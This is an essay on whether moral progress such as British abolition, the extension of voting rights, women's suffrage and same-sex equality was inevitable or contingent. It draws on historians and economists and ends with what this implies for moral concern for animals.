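In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown asks why some Britons stopped ignoring slavery in the 1780s. He does not think they had just discovered it was wrong. Roman lawyers already described slavery as contrary to nature, a custom that nations had adopted for convenience. Brown told 80,000 Hours that defences of slavery, such as Aristotle's claim that some people are slaves by nature, also suggest people had doubts about it. In the sixteenth century, the friar Bartolomé de las Casas disputed the Spanish Crown's right to enslave Native Americans, and the debate led to some limits on the practice.

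Such doubts rarely led to a public campaign. Stamatov (2014), in *Beyond and against capitalism*, gives the example of Horace Walpole, a member of Parliament who complained in a private letter of 1750 that the House had spent a fortnight on ways to make the "horrid traffic" in slaves more effective. Walpole wrote that 46,000 people a year were sold to British colonies and that this chilled his blood, but he did not object in the Commons. In public, merchants and politicians argued about the trade's profits and who should run it.

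In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Brown treats this kind of inaction as normal. People hear of something terrible, agree that it is terrible and go on with their day. He says earlier scholars tended to assume that a change in values was enough to explain the action that followed. He thinks people rarely act on their ethics, so historians have to explain what moved the first few who did.

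### Quakers and the American Revolution

The Quakers, or Society of Friends, were the first community to question slaveholding consistently. *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017) describes a written protest from 1688 in which four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, objected to slavery on the ground that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated. Other Quakers owned and traded slaves, and the objectors needed most of a century to win the argument.

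In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brown begins the explanation with the unusual organisation of the Quakers, who had no priesthood that could silence dissenters as unorthodox. Slavery also required violence and produced great wealth, both of which conflicted with values the Quakers already held. By the mid-eighteenth century many Quakers feared that their faith had declined into habit, and reformers presented opposition to slavery as a way to make the faith strict again. Opposing slavery became a condition of membership in the 1760s and 1770s. At first the Quakers were defining their own community and had no plan to change the empire.

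Where Quakers lived also mattered. In Pennsylvania and the colonies around it, enslaved people usually made up 5 or 10 per cent of the population and did the same work as poor whites. Quakers there knew slavery at first hand, but their society did not depend on it. Barbados, the first major English sugar colony, also had many Quakers, but they never became significant abolitionists, so the religion was not enough by itself.

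Wealthy Quakers in London approved when American Quakers gave up slaveholding, but refused to lobby Parliament against the slave trade. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia, did the most to spread the antislavery argument to non-Quakers, through pamphlets he sent throughout the colonies and England.

The American Revolution gave Benezet a much larger audience. Colonists who objected to new taxes appealed to natural rights, which people have before any government exists. They could not easily appeal to their rights as Britons, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution. Benezet and his allies asked why enslaved Africans did not have natural rights too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves to America. In 1772 a London court ruled in the Somerset case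 that a slaveholder in England could not ship a slave out of the country. Many people took this to mean that English law did not recognise slavery at all, which sharpened the contrast with the colonies.

According to Brown, neither side in this quarrel meant to free anyone, but both had started to describe slavery as somebody's fault rather than as the way the world worked. Britons who called Americans corrupt for owning slaves could show their own virtue by opposing slavery. This is the "moral capital" of Brown's title. He doubts that the idea of natural rights would have led to an antislavery movement without the political quarrel, since Europeans had held that idea for centuries without applying it to enslaved Africans.

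Britain then lost the war, and for a few years its ruling class asked what had gone wrong with the empire. Most of them did not blame slavery, but people who already had doubts about it could now voice those doubts.

### The London committee and its openings

In 1787 a small group in London founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade. Its supporters also had other aims. Wyman-McCarthy mentions Evangelicals who wanted to make piety fashionable. Brown says Benezet is the only opponent of slavery he can think of who did not have another purpose that mattered at least as much, though he does not think this made the others insincere. He considers Thomas Clarkson the most important campaigner in England from beginning to end. Clarkson was 27 when the society was founded and hoped to make his name.

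The committee campaigned against the slave trade but not against slavery itself. Clarkson later explained that Parliament plainly had the right to regulate commerce, whereas freeing slaves would have meant interfering with the planters' property. Campaigners expected that planters who could no longer buy people would treat those they already held better, and that slavery would decline as a result.

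Even a complete ban on the trade was not the obvious demand. Stamatov notes that reformers had drawn up several schemes to regulate the trade and slavery, and argues that sympathy for the enslaved could equally have led to an international code giving them minimal rights. Such a code would have widened the moral circle slightly and perhaps made slavery easier to defend. Charles James Fox, a leading opposition politician, rejected this compromise in 1789, comparing it to regulating robbery.

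The campaigners tried to make people confront what they already knew by circulating a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions, and families across social and religious divides gave up slave-grown sugar. Stamatov suspects that many signed because their neighbours had, and compares the petitions to a charity craze. If he is right, the organisers who collected the first signatures mattered more than the attitudes of the average signer.

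In 1792 the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the Lords postponed the question, and a conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign. Its next opportunity came in 1806, when the prime minister, William Pitt, died. The next ministry included Fox and Lord Grenville, who had both long favoured abolition. They had not taken office for that reason, and the ministry lasted only about a year, but abolition was one of the few things they could agree on. The votes of Caribbean planters who feared new rivals, which Leon-Ablan describes, may also have helped.

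Slavery did not decline after 1807 as the campaigners had hoped. They asked first for a register of slaves, to stop smuggling, and then for better treatment. When the planters did not cooperate, the campaigners demanded gradual and finally immediate emancipation. For much of this time the planters had powerful friends in government and drafted many of the regulations themselves. The Reform Act of 1832, which widened the vote for reasons unrelated to slavery, brought in a Parliament far more willing to listen to abolitionists, and it passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833.

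Both victories therefore depended on political events that the campaigners did not control. But a campaign that lasts for decades needs only one government willing to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 15 per cent chance of such a government in each five-year period. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. Brown told 80,000 Hours that Britain had an antislavery lobby continuously from 1787 to 1838, and agreed that this persistence made its success less contingent. Pitt's death may have determined that abolition came in 1807, but had much less effect on whether it came at all.

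After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain was powerful enough to press its policy on other countries. It signed treaties that let its navy search foreign ships, and by 1853 it had paid about £2.9 million to Portugal and £1.1 million to Spain in return for concessions on the slave trade. Brown thinks Portugal, France and the Netherlands would probably have had no domestic abolition movements without British pressure. If the campaign had succeeded in a weaker country, it might have changed little elsewhere.

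### Did antislavery begin only once?

The case for contingency relies heavily on the claim that a lasting antislavery movement arose only once. Brown goes further and says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force.

Haiti is an exception to that last claim. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, then the richest slave colony in the Americas, rose against the French in 1791 and won independence in 1804, three years before Britain banned even the slave trade. Brown attributes much of their success to the conditions of that revolutionary period, and no earlier revolt had ended slavery so permanently. Slavery could therefore end without a campaign in London, but the example might not have spread by itself, since planters elsewhere kept their slaves and the Atlantic trade remained large for another four decades.

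Some northern American states also moved before Britain. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual emancipation in 1780, seven years before the London committee met, and Brown thinks that Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding even without the Revolution. But these states are weak evidence that antislavery had a separate origin in America, because Benezet's pamphlets circulated on both sides of the Atlantic. They also had less to lose. Historians distinguish "societies with slaves", in which slavery was legal but marginal, from "slave societies", whose whole economy and social order relied on it. Massachusetts was a society with slaves, so its readiness to act is a poor guide to what Jamaica or South Carolina would have done.

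Other early cases had narrower aims:

- Georgia's founders banned slavery in 1735. Anthis and Anthis think the motive was probably security, because Spain was offering freedom to slaves who would fight for it from nearby Florida.
- Islamic revival movements in West Africa tried to stop the sale of Muslims to Christian traders. Brown told 80,000 Hours that they did not oppose slavery as such.
- The Catholic Church in Spanish and Portuguese America urged masters to let slaves marry, worship and sometimes buy their freedom, while the Jesuits remained the largest corporate slaveholders in the Americas.
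- Denmark banned its slave trade before Britain did, but Stamatov believes it did so because it expected the British to act.

A narrower version of the single-origin claim passes this test. Only one lasting campaign set out to end slavery everywhere on principle, and it began among people on both sides of the North Atlantic who read one another's work and exchanged letters. Later campaigns drew on it directly. The American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison visited the British leaders to learn from them, and one of their speakers, George Thompson, toured the United States soon after the Act of 1833. Anthis and Anthis therefore treat the later abolitions as weak additional evidence, though they add that other countries probably influenced Britain too.

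How much we can infer about inevitability from the antislavery movement's single origin depends on which centuries we count. Rome and medieval Europe long went without such a movement, which suggests that one was unlikely under those conditions. We can infer less about societies with cheap print and a parliament open to petitions, because Britain produced a movement within a few generations of having both, and that is too short a time for the absence of one elsewhere to be strong evidence.

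Other developments could also have taken the place of some of the steps. Methodists and other evangelicals resented planters who kept slaves from hearing the gospel, and Brown suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that, without the Quakers, this resentment might have led to antislavery instead.

France and Catalonia are the closest we have to a second test of the economic explanation. Figueroa and Fouka found that British industrialists tended to oppose slavery, but according to Stamatov, merchants and industrialists in late eighteenth-century France, and later in Catalonia, firmly supported it. The rise of an industrial class therefore did not reliably lead to opposition to slavery. Britain may have differed because its manufacturers had a campaign to join. Two cases cannot settle this, but they are evidence against the view that any industrialising country would have followed the British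 path.

### How unlikely was abolition?

MacAskill and Brown agree that slavery's end was not inevitable, but MacAskill makes the stronger claim. In *What We Owe the Future* he argues that economic change would not have ended slavery by itself and that nobody can show moral attitudes were bound to change, so abolition might never have happened. Elsewhere he is more cautious. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes him as saying that abolition "at least arguably, was significantly contingent".

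"Might never" is a weak claim, since even a 2 per cent chance would make it true, but it is still hard to support for the very long run. To show that slavery could have lasted another thousand years, one would have to rule out economic decline and the campaign of 1787, and also consider every later movement, revolt or war that might have ended it.

Brown's own estimates suggest something closer to a delay in abolition. He thinks slavery could have lasted "well into the 20th century" despite industrialisation and machinery. He rejects the idea that abolition was a natural part of modernisation, but adds that he is not saying it was "unlikely or highly contingent". That qualification is hard to reconcile with the 80,000 Hours interview, where he calls the changes of the nineteenth century "very unlikely" given the state of the world in the eighteenth.

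The two statements may be compatible if they refer to different starting points. Brown says in the longer interview that the least likely step was the appearance of a movement at all, and that legislation became far more likely once one existed. Suppose that in 1750 a lasting movement had a 20 per cent chance of arising. Suppose also that slavery had an 80 per cent chance of ending by 1900 with a movement and a 10 per cent chance without one. The overall chance is then

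0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

Abolition by 1900 should have seemed unlikely to an observer in 1750 but likely to one in 1790. Brown gives no figures for these odds and may not have a settled view of them.

Some of his arguments do support a very long delay. He knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. He also points out that slavery was never only a way to produce crops. Owners have used enslaved people as servants, soldiers and clerks, and for sexual exploitation, and machines would not have removed those uses. He calls it wishful thinking to suppose that people would not have exploited others in these ways if the law had allowed it.

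Brown is cautious about what would have happened without particular events. He thinks slavery would not have become a political issue in the same way without the American Revolution, because everyone with power in the empire benefited from keeping quiet about it. Colonists had resisted the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, so they would hardly have accepted London's rules on slaveholding. If Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one. Brown says there is no way to know more than that. He describes historians' skills as retrospective, which is a reason not to read his work as a forecast for other causes.

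### Enslaved people and mass politics

Critics say MacAskill gives reformers too much credit. Schliesser notes that the book never mentions Abraham Lincoln or the leaders of the Haitian Revolution, Toussaint Louverture and Jean-Jacques Dessalines, and he does not recall any mention of the American Civil War. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* objects that MacAskill discusses the resistance of the enslaved only in passing, while spending many pages on Benjamin Lay, an early Quaker abolitionist known for dramatic protests against slave owners, and leaving out Lay's politics. Marcus Rediker, the biographer on whom MacAskill relies, presents Lay as a radical who rejected the values of the marketplace as well as slavery.

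MacAskill sets resistance aside because it was common to slave societies everywhere. That is a fair reason when explaining how the campaign began, but less so when explaining how slavery ended. Wyman-McCarthy notes that scholars distinguish abolitionism, a social movement made up largely of white Britons, from abolition, in which enslaved and formerly enslaved people played a much larger part. War ended slavery in Haiti and in the American South, and Leon-Ablan's work suggests that revolts also shifted votes in 1833. Anyone who claims that slavery might have lasted indefinitely without the reformers has to allow for these other ways it could have ended.

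Some historians before Brown argued that the leaders were only following a surge in public opinion. Brown told 80,000 Hours that he began his research determined not to tell a story of heroes, but came to believe that a movement has to start with particular people doing particular things. He concedes that he gave too little weight to the fact that none of the leaders really asked the enslaved what they wanted. Nearly all the leaders expected freed people to go on working, and few if any regarded them as equals.

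### Brown's comparison with eating meat

Brown uses meat to show how people can live with a practice they know to be wrong. He told 80,000 Hours that he eats a lot of it and knows he has no good ethical defence. He thinks his generation understands perfectly well what it is doing, though people in 50 or 200 years may suppose that it did not. He adds that the cruelty is easy to ignore because meat simply appears in a shop or on a plate. He draws a parallel with abolitionists, who had to remind people where their sugar came from.

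If this comparison is right, surveys in which most people agree that farm animals suffer are weak evidence that reform is near. Most Britons seem to have felt uneasy about slavery for generations before they did anything about it.

The comparison also has a discouraging side. Brown observes that it was easy for people in Britain to oppose slavery because almost all of the change they asked for would happen overseas. By Kaufmann and Pape's estimate, the country eventually paid a great deal, but the cost was spread over sixty years and someone signing a petition in Nottingham would hardly have noticed it. A ban on factory farming would immediately affect what most households eat and what they pay for it, so in this respect people who eat meat are closer to the Quakers of Barbados than to those of Pennsylvania.

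Brown imagines a future in which people look back on meat with horror, but also one in which food science has given them a vast choice of other things to eat. He does not expect conscience alone to bring about this change. He likewise argues that ideals were not enough to end slavery, and that abolition also had to seem useful to important people. For Britons after the American war, opposing slavery was a way to recover a sense of national virtue. Advocates for farm animals would need to find influential people who stand to gain in some comparable way.

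## The vote, women's rights and same-sex equality compared across countries

Countries extended the vote at different dates and often in several steps, so historians have dozens of cases to compare, whereas antislavery is close to a single case. The British Parliament widened the male electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, gave the vote to many women over 30 in 1918, and gave it to women on equal terms with men in 1928. *Forging the Franchise* (2018), by the political scientist Dawn Langan Teele, reports that no country let women vote in national elections in the 1880s, but that women were voting in nearly thirty by 1920.

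All these reforms raise the same puzzle, which is why the people who held power agreed to share it.

### Fear of revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites shared the vote with poorer men because they feared revolution. In their model, the poor can threaten a revolt only now and then, for instance during a slump or after a lost war. If the elite just taxed itself and handed out the money, the poor would expect the payments to stop once the danger had passed. Giving them the vote is a more credible promise because they can keep setting taxes when there is no threat of revolt.

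A made-up example shows how this works. Say that redistribution is worth 10 a year to a poor household, and that a payment next year counts for 90 per cent of the same payment today. Permanent redistribution through the vote is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. If the elite keeps power, the household gets 10 now but later payments only in years of unrest. With a probability q of unrest in any later year, the elite's offer is worth

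10 + 90q.

If a revolt would be worth 50 to the household, the offer is good enough when q is above about 0.44. Below that, only the vote will prevent a revolt. (In 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to their paper, but this example rests only on its own arithmetic.)

The surprising implication is that a working class that can often threaten the elite may get welfare payments instead of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe and an early welfare state, became a full democracy only after its armies collapsed in 1918.

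They reject the idea that elites simply came to believe in equality. Educated Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine since the early nineteenth century, yet the vote came much later in Sweden and Germany than in France. The dates of reform match periods of unrest better. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1832 reform, said he meant "to prevent the necessity of revolution" and that he opposed universal suffrage. His words aren't conclusive, since a politician trying to win over nervous aristocrats had good reason to mention revolution.

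### Advantage to part of the elite

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) show in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that part of an elite could want a larger electorate even if the elite faced no threat. Their argument concerns patronage, the jobs and favours politicians give to particular supporters.

In a hypothetical town with 100 voters, 30 of them undecided, a politician has 100 to spend. He could give each undecided voter favours worth about 3.3, or build a sewer worth 1 to everybody. The favours would win more votes, but the other 70 voters would get nothing. If the town enfranchises another 10,000 people, 3,000 of them undecided, the same money would give each undecided voter favours worth only about 0.03. The sewer would now win more votes, and the 70 original voters who would have got nothing are better off, although each has lost almost all of their influence.

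British cities badly needed sewers in the 1830s, when life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years and cholera killed rich people as well as poor. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of that money went on water, drains and roads. Poor relief fell over the century, from 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 per cent. This fall fits poorly with the theory that the elite extended the vote to promise redistribution, though Lizzeri and Persico point out that workers may have gained less directly, such as through legal trade unions.

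They present their account as a complement to the explanation based on fear of revolt. Both explanations could be true, and both imply that reform is likely in any industrialising country with crowded cities and an angry working class. Neither depends much on people having widened their moral concern.

### What riots did to the vote of 1831

The Swing riots are an unusually good test of the fear account. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers in southern and eastern England burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from landowners. Elections took place just before and just after the main wave of riots. The second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs supported and nearly all Tories opposed.

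Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After adjusting for earlier Whig support and local conditions, they found that each extra riot raised the share of a constituency's seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points. Across England, that share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it by 5.2 points, to 48.1 per cent. They call this about half of the increase, but it is closer to two-fifths.

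Two results count against the possibility that labourers rioted in places already turning towards reform. The riots had no significant relationship with the results of the 1830 election, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no significant effect in 1831. Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks, near where the riots began, to predict the number of riots in each constituency. Riots spread along the roads, and travel time should not otherwise have changed how people voted. This method gave an effect about five times as large. With an average of 9.5 riots near each constituency, it implies a rise of 24 points, far more than the Whigs gained, so the estimate seems too high unless they were losing many seats for some other reason.

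The labourers' violence helped to bring about the Act of 1832, but they had no clear demands about Parliament and the Act gave them no vote. It raised the electorate from 2 or 3 per cent of the English population to between 4 and 6 per cent, mainly by admitting middle-class householders.

Peaceful pressure may have mattered more at an earlier stage. On 22 March 1831, before the election, the House of Commons approved the bill in principle by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, compared the 466 English MPs who were present. Rural riots had no detectable effect on them, perhaps because many MPs spent the winter in London. Violence in towns seemed to increase support for the bill, but the effect was not statistically significant once Aidt and Franck accounted for petitions and reform meetings, which still mattered. Their estimates suggest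 that about ten more MPs would have backed the bill if every MP had faced a high level of petitioning (the 75th percentile) instead of a low one (the 25th). Self-interest also mattered, since MPs were more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats.

Economic development seems to have been less important. In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, an earlier paper on the same reform, Aidt and Franck found only limited support for modernisation theory, which holds that growing wealth and industry lead to democracy.

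The bill had a majority of one, so it could have failed if a couple of MPs had changed their minds. It could also have failed at four other points. The Whigs formed a government only because the Tories could not agree on a leader, and they then needed to win the 1831 election. The House of Lords rejected the bill that autumn, and in May 1832 Grey offered his resignation. Further unrest in the industrial towns persuaded the king to promise enough new lords to pass it. The date of reform was therefore highly contingent, but it's much harder to believe that Britain would have kept its old electoral system indefinitely, because in 1840 there would still have been crowded cities without MPs and people petitioning from them.

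One Act cannot establish a general rule, but *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports that credible threats of revolution also tended to produce reform elsewhere in Europe and in Africa.

### Women's suffrage and party competition

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the vote for British women as an exception to their theory. The suffragettes, the militant wing of the women's movement, bombed railway stations and cut telegraph lines, but nobody thought they could overthrow the state. Women's votes were also unlikely to move much income from rich to poor. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore attribute women's suffrage to a change in social values.

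Teele disagrees, arguing that male politicians in most countries fiercely resisted women's suffrage until they saw an electoral advantage in it. She finds that women in the United States, France and the United Kingdom won the vote when a broad suffrage movement allied itself with a party that needed votes.

Teele argues that a party in a close contest has a reason to look for new voters, but will enfranchise women only if it expects them to support it. Suffragists could provide evidence of that support and an organisation to bring women to the polls. To do so, she explains in Omnia, a University of Pennsylvania magazine, they had to build a movement that crossed social divisions, which was difficult because women differed from one another as much as men did. She gives much of the credit for Britain's 1918 Act to an alliance between the young Labour Party and Liberal suffragists. In *Militancy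 shines on the big screen* (2015), she criticises films about the suffragettes for leaving out the tens of thousands of women who campaigned without violence.

Teele limits the claim to countries where women gained the vote gradually, which she says were the most common type. Politicians also had reasons to misstate their motives, so we can't always tell whether a party acted out of conviction or for an expected gain. But her account, unlike a general change in values, explains why men with similar views about women voted for suffrage in one decade and against it in another.

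It also suggests that women are likely to win the vote eventually in a competitive democracy if they are organised enough to offer parties their support, because some party will probably need their votes at some point. The date depends on how close the elections are and who expects to win them.

### When countries began to copy one another

Women now have the legal right to vote in almost every country that holds national elections. That such different societies reached the same result suggests, but doesn't prove, that women's suffrage was bound to come. The sociologists Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan (1997) tested part of this idea in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, which covers 133 countries between 1890 and 1990. They used event-history analysis to estimate how a country's chance of adopting women's suffrage in a given year depended on conditions at that time.

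Researchers found that national conditions, such as the strength of a country's own suffrage movement, mattered more in countries that gave women the vote early. Over the century, these conditions became less important as international links and the example of other countries grew more influential. Governments increasingly treated votes for women as a normal part of being a modern state. Many colonies that became independent after 1945 gave women the vote from the start, without the long campaigns of Britain or the United States.

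Galton's problem therefore applies to women's suffrage too, so a hundred countries that have it can't be counted as a hundred independent cases. If the early campaigns had failed, later governments would have had a different example to copy, and many might have written constitutions that gave only men the vote.

Even so, women's suffrage had more early cases than antislavery did. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Finland in 1906, under very different political conditions, although suffragists in many countries were already in contact. Once countries adopt a reform mainly by imitation, it can become nearly inevitable for latecomers even if it was uncertain for the pioneers. By 1960, the government of a democracy without women's suffrage had to justify excluding women to foreigners and to its own citizens.

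### Switzerland's two referendums

Swiss men resisted that pressure for longer than almost anyone else in Europe. In February 1959 about two-thirds of those voting rejected a proposal to let women vote in federal elections. In February 1971 about two-thirds accepted a similar one. German women had been voting for more than fifty years by then, and French women since 1945.

Switzerland was rich, stable and highly literate, and nearly all its men had been able to vote since 1848. If wealth and education were enough, it should have been among the first countries to give women the vote. Defeat or occupation in the world wars hastened women's suffrage in Germany, Austria, France and Italy by forcing them to rebuild their political systems, but Switzerland escaped both wars. Its constitution also made the reform harder to pass, because a majority of male voters and a majority of cantons (the member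 states of the federation) had to approve it in a referendum.

The referendum rule made the route that Teele describes much harder to use in Switzerland. British suffragists needed to persuade a few hundred MPs, many of whom had reason to think about the next election. Swiss party leaders could make a bargain with suffragists but could not guarantee its outcome, because the decision rested with male voters, who did not have to seek re-election. The federal parliament approved the 1959 proposal, but the voters rejected it.

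Swiss opinion changed partly because some cantons set an example. Three French-speaking cantons voted for women's suffrage in 1959 and soon let women vote in cantonal elections, and several others followed. In 1968 the federal government considered signing the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation that would have let it keep excluding women. Women's groups objected, and thousands of people marched on Bern in 1969. Even after women gained the federal vote in 1971, the men of the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden kept them out of its local votes until the federal court overruled the men in 1990.

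The Swiss case is strong evidence that a rich democracy could delay a reform by half a century, but weak evidence that the reform might never have come, because Swiss voters changed their minds in only twelve years. Still, nobody knows how long they would have held out if every neighbouring country had also denied women the vote.

### The fast change in attitudes to same-sex relations

Attitudes to same-sex relations seem to have changed faster than attitudes to slavery or women's suffrage. In the United States, the share of people who approved of sexual relations between adults of the same sex rose from 20 per cent in 1990 to 60 per cent in 2020, according to Figueroa and Fouka. Opinion sometimes jumped rather than changing smoothly.

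Generational replacement, in which older people who disapprove die and younger people who approve take their place, cannot explain the whole change. Roughly half of American adults in 2020 were children or not yet born in 1990. If approval in the older half had stayed at 20 per cent, everyone in the younger half would have had to approve for the total to reach 60 per cent.

In reality many young people disapproved, which means many older people must have changed their minds. Suppose approval in 2020 was 70 per cent in the younger half and 50 per cent in the older half. The older half's change of mind would then account for 15 of the 40 points. Generational replacement would account for at most the remaining 25, because some of the younger half also changed their views as adults.

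Steady growth in income and education does not easily explain a sudden jump in approval. Fernández, Parsa and Viarengo (2019) proposed that AIDS gave gay people a stronger reason to come out and organise, and found that approval rose more in American states with higher rates of AIDS. Figueroa and Fouka cite the paper as evidence that epidemics can trigger social change. The finding is only suggestive, because those states may also have had larger cities and more visible gay communities, which could have changed opinion without the epidemic.

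The explanation fits because gay people, unusually for a minority, grow up in families of every class, region and religion. When many of them came out within a few years, millions of people who had disapproved of a distant minority learned that it included a son or a colleague. Gay people were too few to win elections by themselves and posed no threat of revolution, but they could speak to people who already cared about them.

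Legal equality for same-sex couples has spread quickly, but not everywhere. The Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2001, and more than thirty countries have followed. Switzerland did so by referendum in 2021, with 64 per cent in favour. Its referendum system had delayed women's suffrage for decades, but it delayed same-sex marriage for much less time. More than sixty countries still criminalise same-sex relations. The evidence for inevitability is therefore weaker than for women's suffrage, and comes mostly from rich democracies that influence one another.

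### Likely outcomes and open dates

Success looked most certain where excluding a group had become damaging to those in power and some of them expected to gain from including it. Votes for working men in industrial Europe fit this pattern well. The excluded men were a majority, they lived close together in growing cities, and their labour kept the factories running. Women lacked the same power to threaten the state, but they made up about half of the potential electorate, which gave parties a lasting reason to court them. New voters could also protect their right to vote, since any politician who proposed removing it would have to face them at the next election.

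The dates of these reforms depended on much less predictable things, including wars, divided parties, one-vote majorities and rules about whose consent was needed. These could shift a reform by decades, as they did in Switzerland. It is hard to support the claim that industrial democracies might never have extended the vote. Such claims are more plausible for countries that mainly followed foreign examples, and for same-sex equality where gay people cannot safely come out.

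In all of these cases, the people who stood to benefit did much to win their own rights. They petitioned, marched, went on strike, rioted, joined parties or came out to their relatives. Even enslaved people, who had no legal means of protest, could revolt. Changes in values may have helped them, but there is little evidence that politicians acted on values alone. The history of the vote therefore gives little reason to expect the same success for those who, like animals, must rely entirely on others to press their case.

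## Whether moral concern spreads by reasoning from one group to the next

If concern for animals is to grow by default, something other than pressure from animals must drive it, and reasoning is the obvious candidate. If people who accept an argument for one group find it hard to reject the same argument for the next, moral concern should eventually extend to animals, even if nobody can say when.

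Singer gives the best-known version of this view in *The Expanding Circle*. He starts from evolution, which can explain why our ancestors helped their relatives and people who returned favours. Once they could speak, they also had to justify their conduct to one another, and the rest of his argument concerns what a justification commits a person to. In outline:

1. Someone who wants her neighbours to accept what she does can't just say that it benefits her, because that gives them no reason to accept it.
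2. She has to offer reasons that they could accept from their own positions, which means treating her interests as no more important than similar interests of theirs.
3. She can then ask the same question about the whole group. "They are my people" is no better as an answer to outsiders than "it benefits me" was to her neighbours.
4. She can also ask it about her species. If pain matters because of what it is like for whoever feels it, a pig's pain matters too.

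Singer compares starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator, because people may end up somewhere they never meant to go.

People within a group are under social pressure to give reasons for how they treat each other, because their neighbours can complain or stop cooperating, which pigs can't do. Someone who cares only about her own group may also have a principle that justifies this, for instance that people owe fair treatment only to those who can return it. She is being consistent, so Singer has to show that her principle is wrong.

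A common reply is that such principles also exclude some humans. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo objects on these grounds to the view that only rational beings matter, since many humans lack advanced language and reason. A person who cares about infants for their own sake needs some other basis for that concern. If that basis is the capacity to suffer, it also covers many animals.

According to Sebo, Western philosophers have become more inclusive partly because of ethical arguments like this one and partly because they changed their minds about which animals are sentient. Anthis and Paez give an example of the second kind of change. Many scientists dismissed Donald Griffin, famous for discovering echolocation in bats, for even raising the topic of animal awareness. But in 2012 a group of prominent neuroscientists declared that humans are not unique in having the brain structures that generate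 consciousness. People may therefore sometimes widen their moral concern just by applying values they already hold to new facts.

### Pinker and Huemer on the direction of history

The psychologist Steven Pinker uses Singer's argument to explain historical change in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He treats reasoning as one of five forces that reduced violence. The other four are strong states, commerce, the growing influence of women, and cosmopolitanism, meaning wider contact with other people's lives through travel, reading and the media. He suggests that cheaper books and rising literacy helped set off the eighteenth-century campaigns against torture and slavery by exposing readers to arguments and points of view from outside their own circle.

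Literacy fits the timing better than wealth does, since books spread before incomes rose sharply. But literacy alone can't explain where antislavery began. The Dutch were among the most literate people in Europe, yet Brown doubts they would have had an abolition movement without British pressure.

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) that liberal values are objectively true and that people are gradually coming to recognise them, with less biased individuals leading the way. He observes that over the centuries societies around the world have moved in the same broad direction, against slavery, torture and conquest and towards equal respect for individuals. In his view, genes change too slowly to explain this, and random cultural drift would not keep to one direction.

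If Huemer is right, concern for animals should come sooner or later, assuming it is part of the moral truth. But convergence is good evidence of truth only if societies reached their views separately. Countries often copied one another's reforms or adopted them under pressure, so Huemer has far fewer independent cases than a list of countries suggests. The trend also looks less consistent once animals are included, because factory farming grew in the same decades that liberal values spread fastest. Huemer himself has argued against buying factory-farmed meat. Even if people do tend to move toward the moral truth, they may do so very slowly.

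### Favourable conditions

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, also philosophers, argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that people reason their way to an inclusive morality only when conditions allow it. Some water fleas grow a protective helmet only if they detect chemical traces of predators, and Buchanan and Powell think human morality responds to signs of danger in a similar way. For our ancestors, strangers could bring disease, compete for scarce food or attack. People who perceive such threats tend to keep their concern within the group. Those who are safe, healthy and well fed are freer to question their group's norms and extend concern to outsiders.

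On this account, inclusive morality can be undone. If a politician persuades people that a minority spreads disease or is planning violence, those people may withdraw their concern for the minority, even though they are as safe as before.

The history of abolition fits this account fairly well. Parliament banned the slave trade during a war with Napoleon, but enslaved Africans posed no threat to people in Britain. Planters in Jamaica, who lived in fear of revolt, resisted abolition far longer. They also had much more money at stake, so fear may have added little to their resistance. Switzerland was peaceful and prosperous when its men voted against women's suffrage in 1959, so favourable conditions are not enough.

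The theory is less helpful for farm animals, because hardly anyone sees a chicken as an enemy. People seem to exclude chickens from moral concern mainly because they want to eat them, and feeling secure does not remove that motive.

### What students did after a class on meat

If reasoning widens concern, people who study a good argument for animals should treat them better. Some findings gave reason to doubt this. Schwitzgebel's *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013) reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two sets of data on student donations and found no overall effect of ethics teaching, though he thought the evidence too limited for a firm conclusion. He and Joshua Rust also found that professional ethicists behaved no better than other professors on measures such as giving to charity and stealing library books. Philosophy professors were much more likely than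 other professors to call eating meat wrong, but reported eating it at about the same rate.

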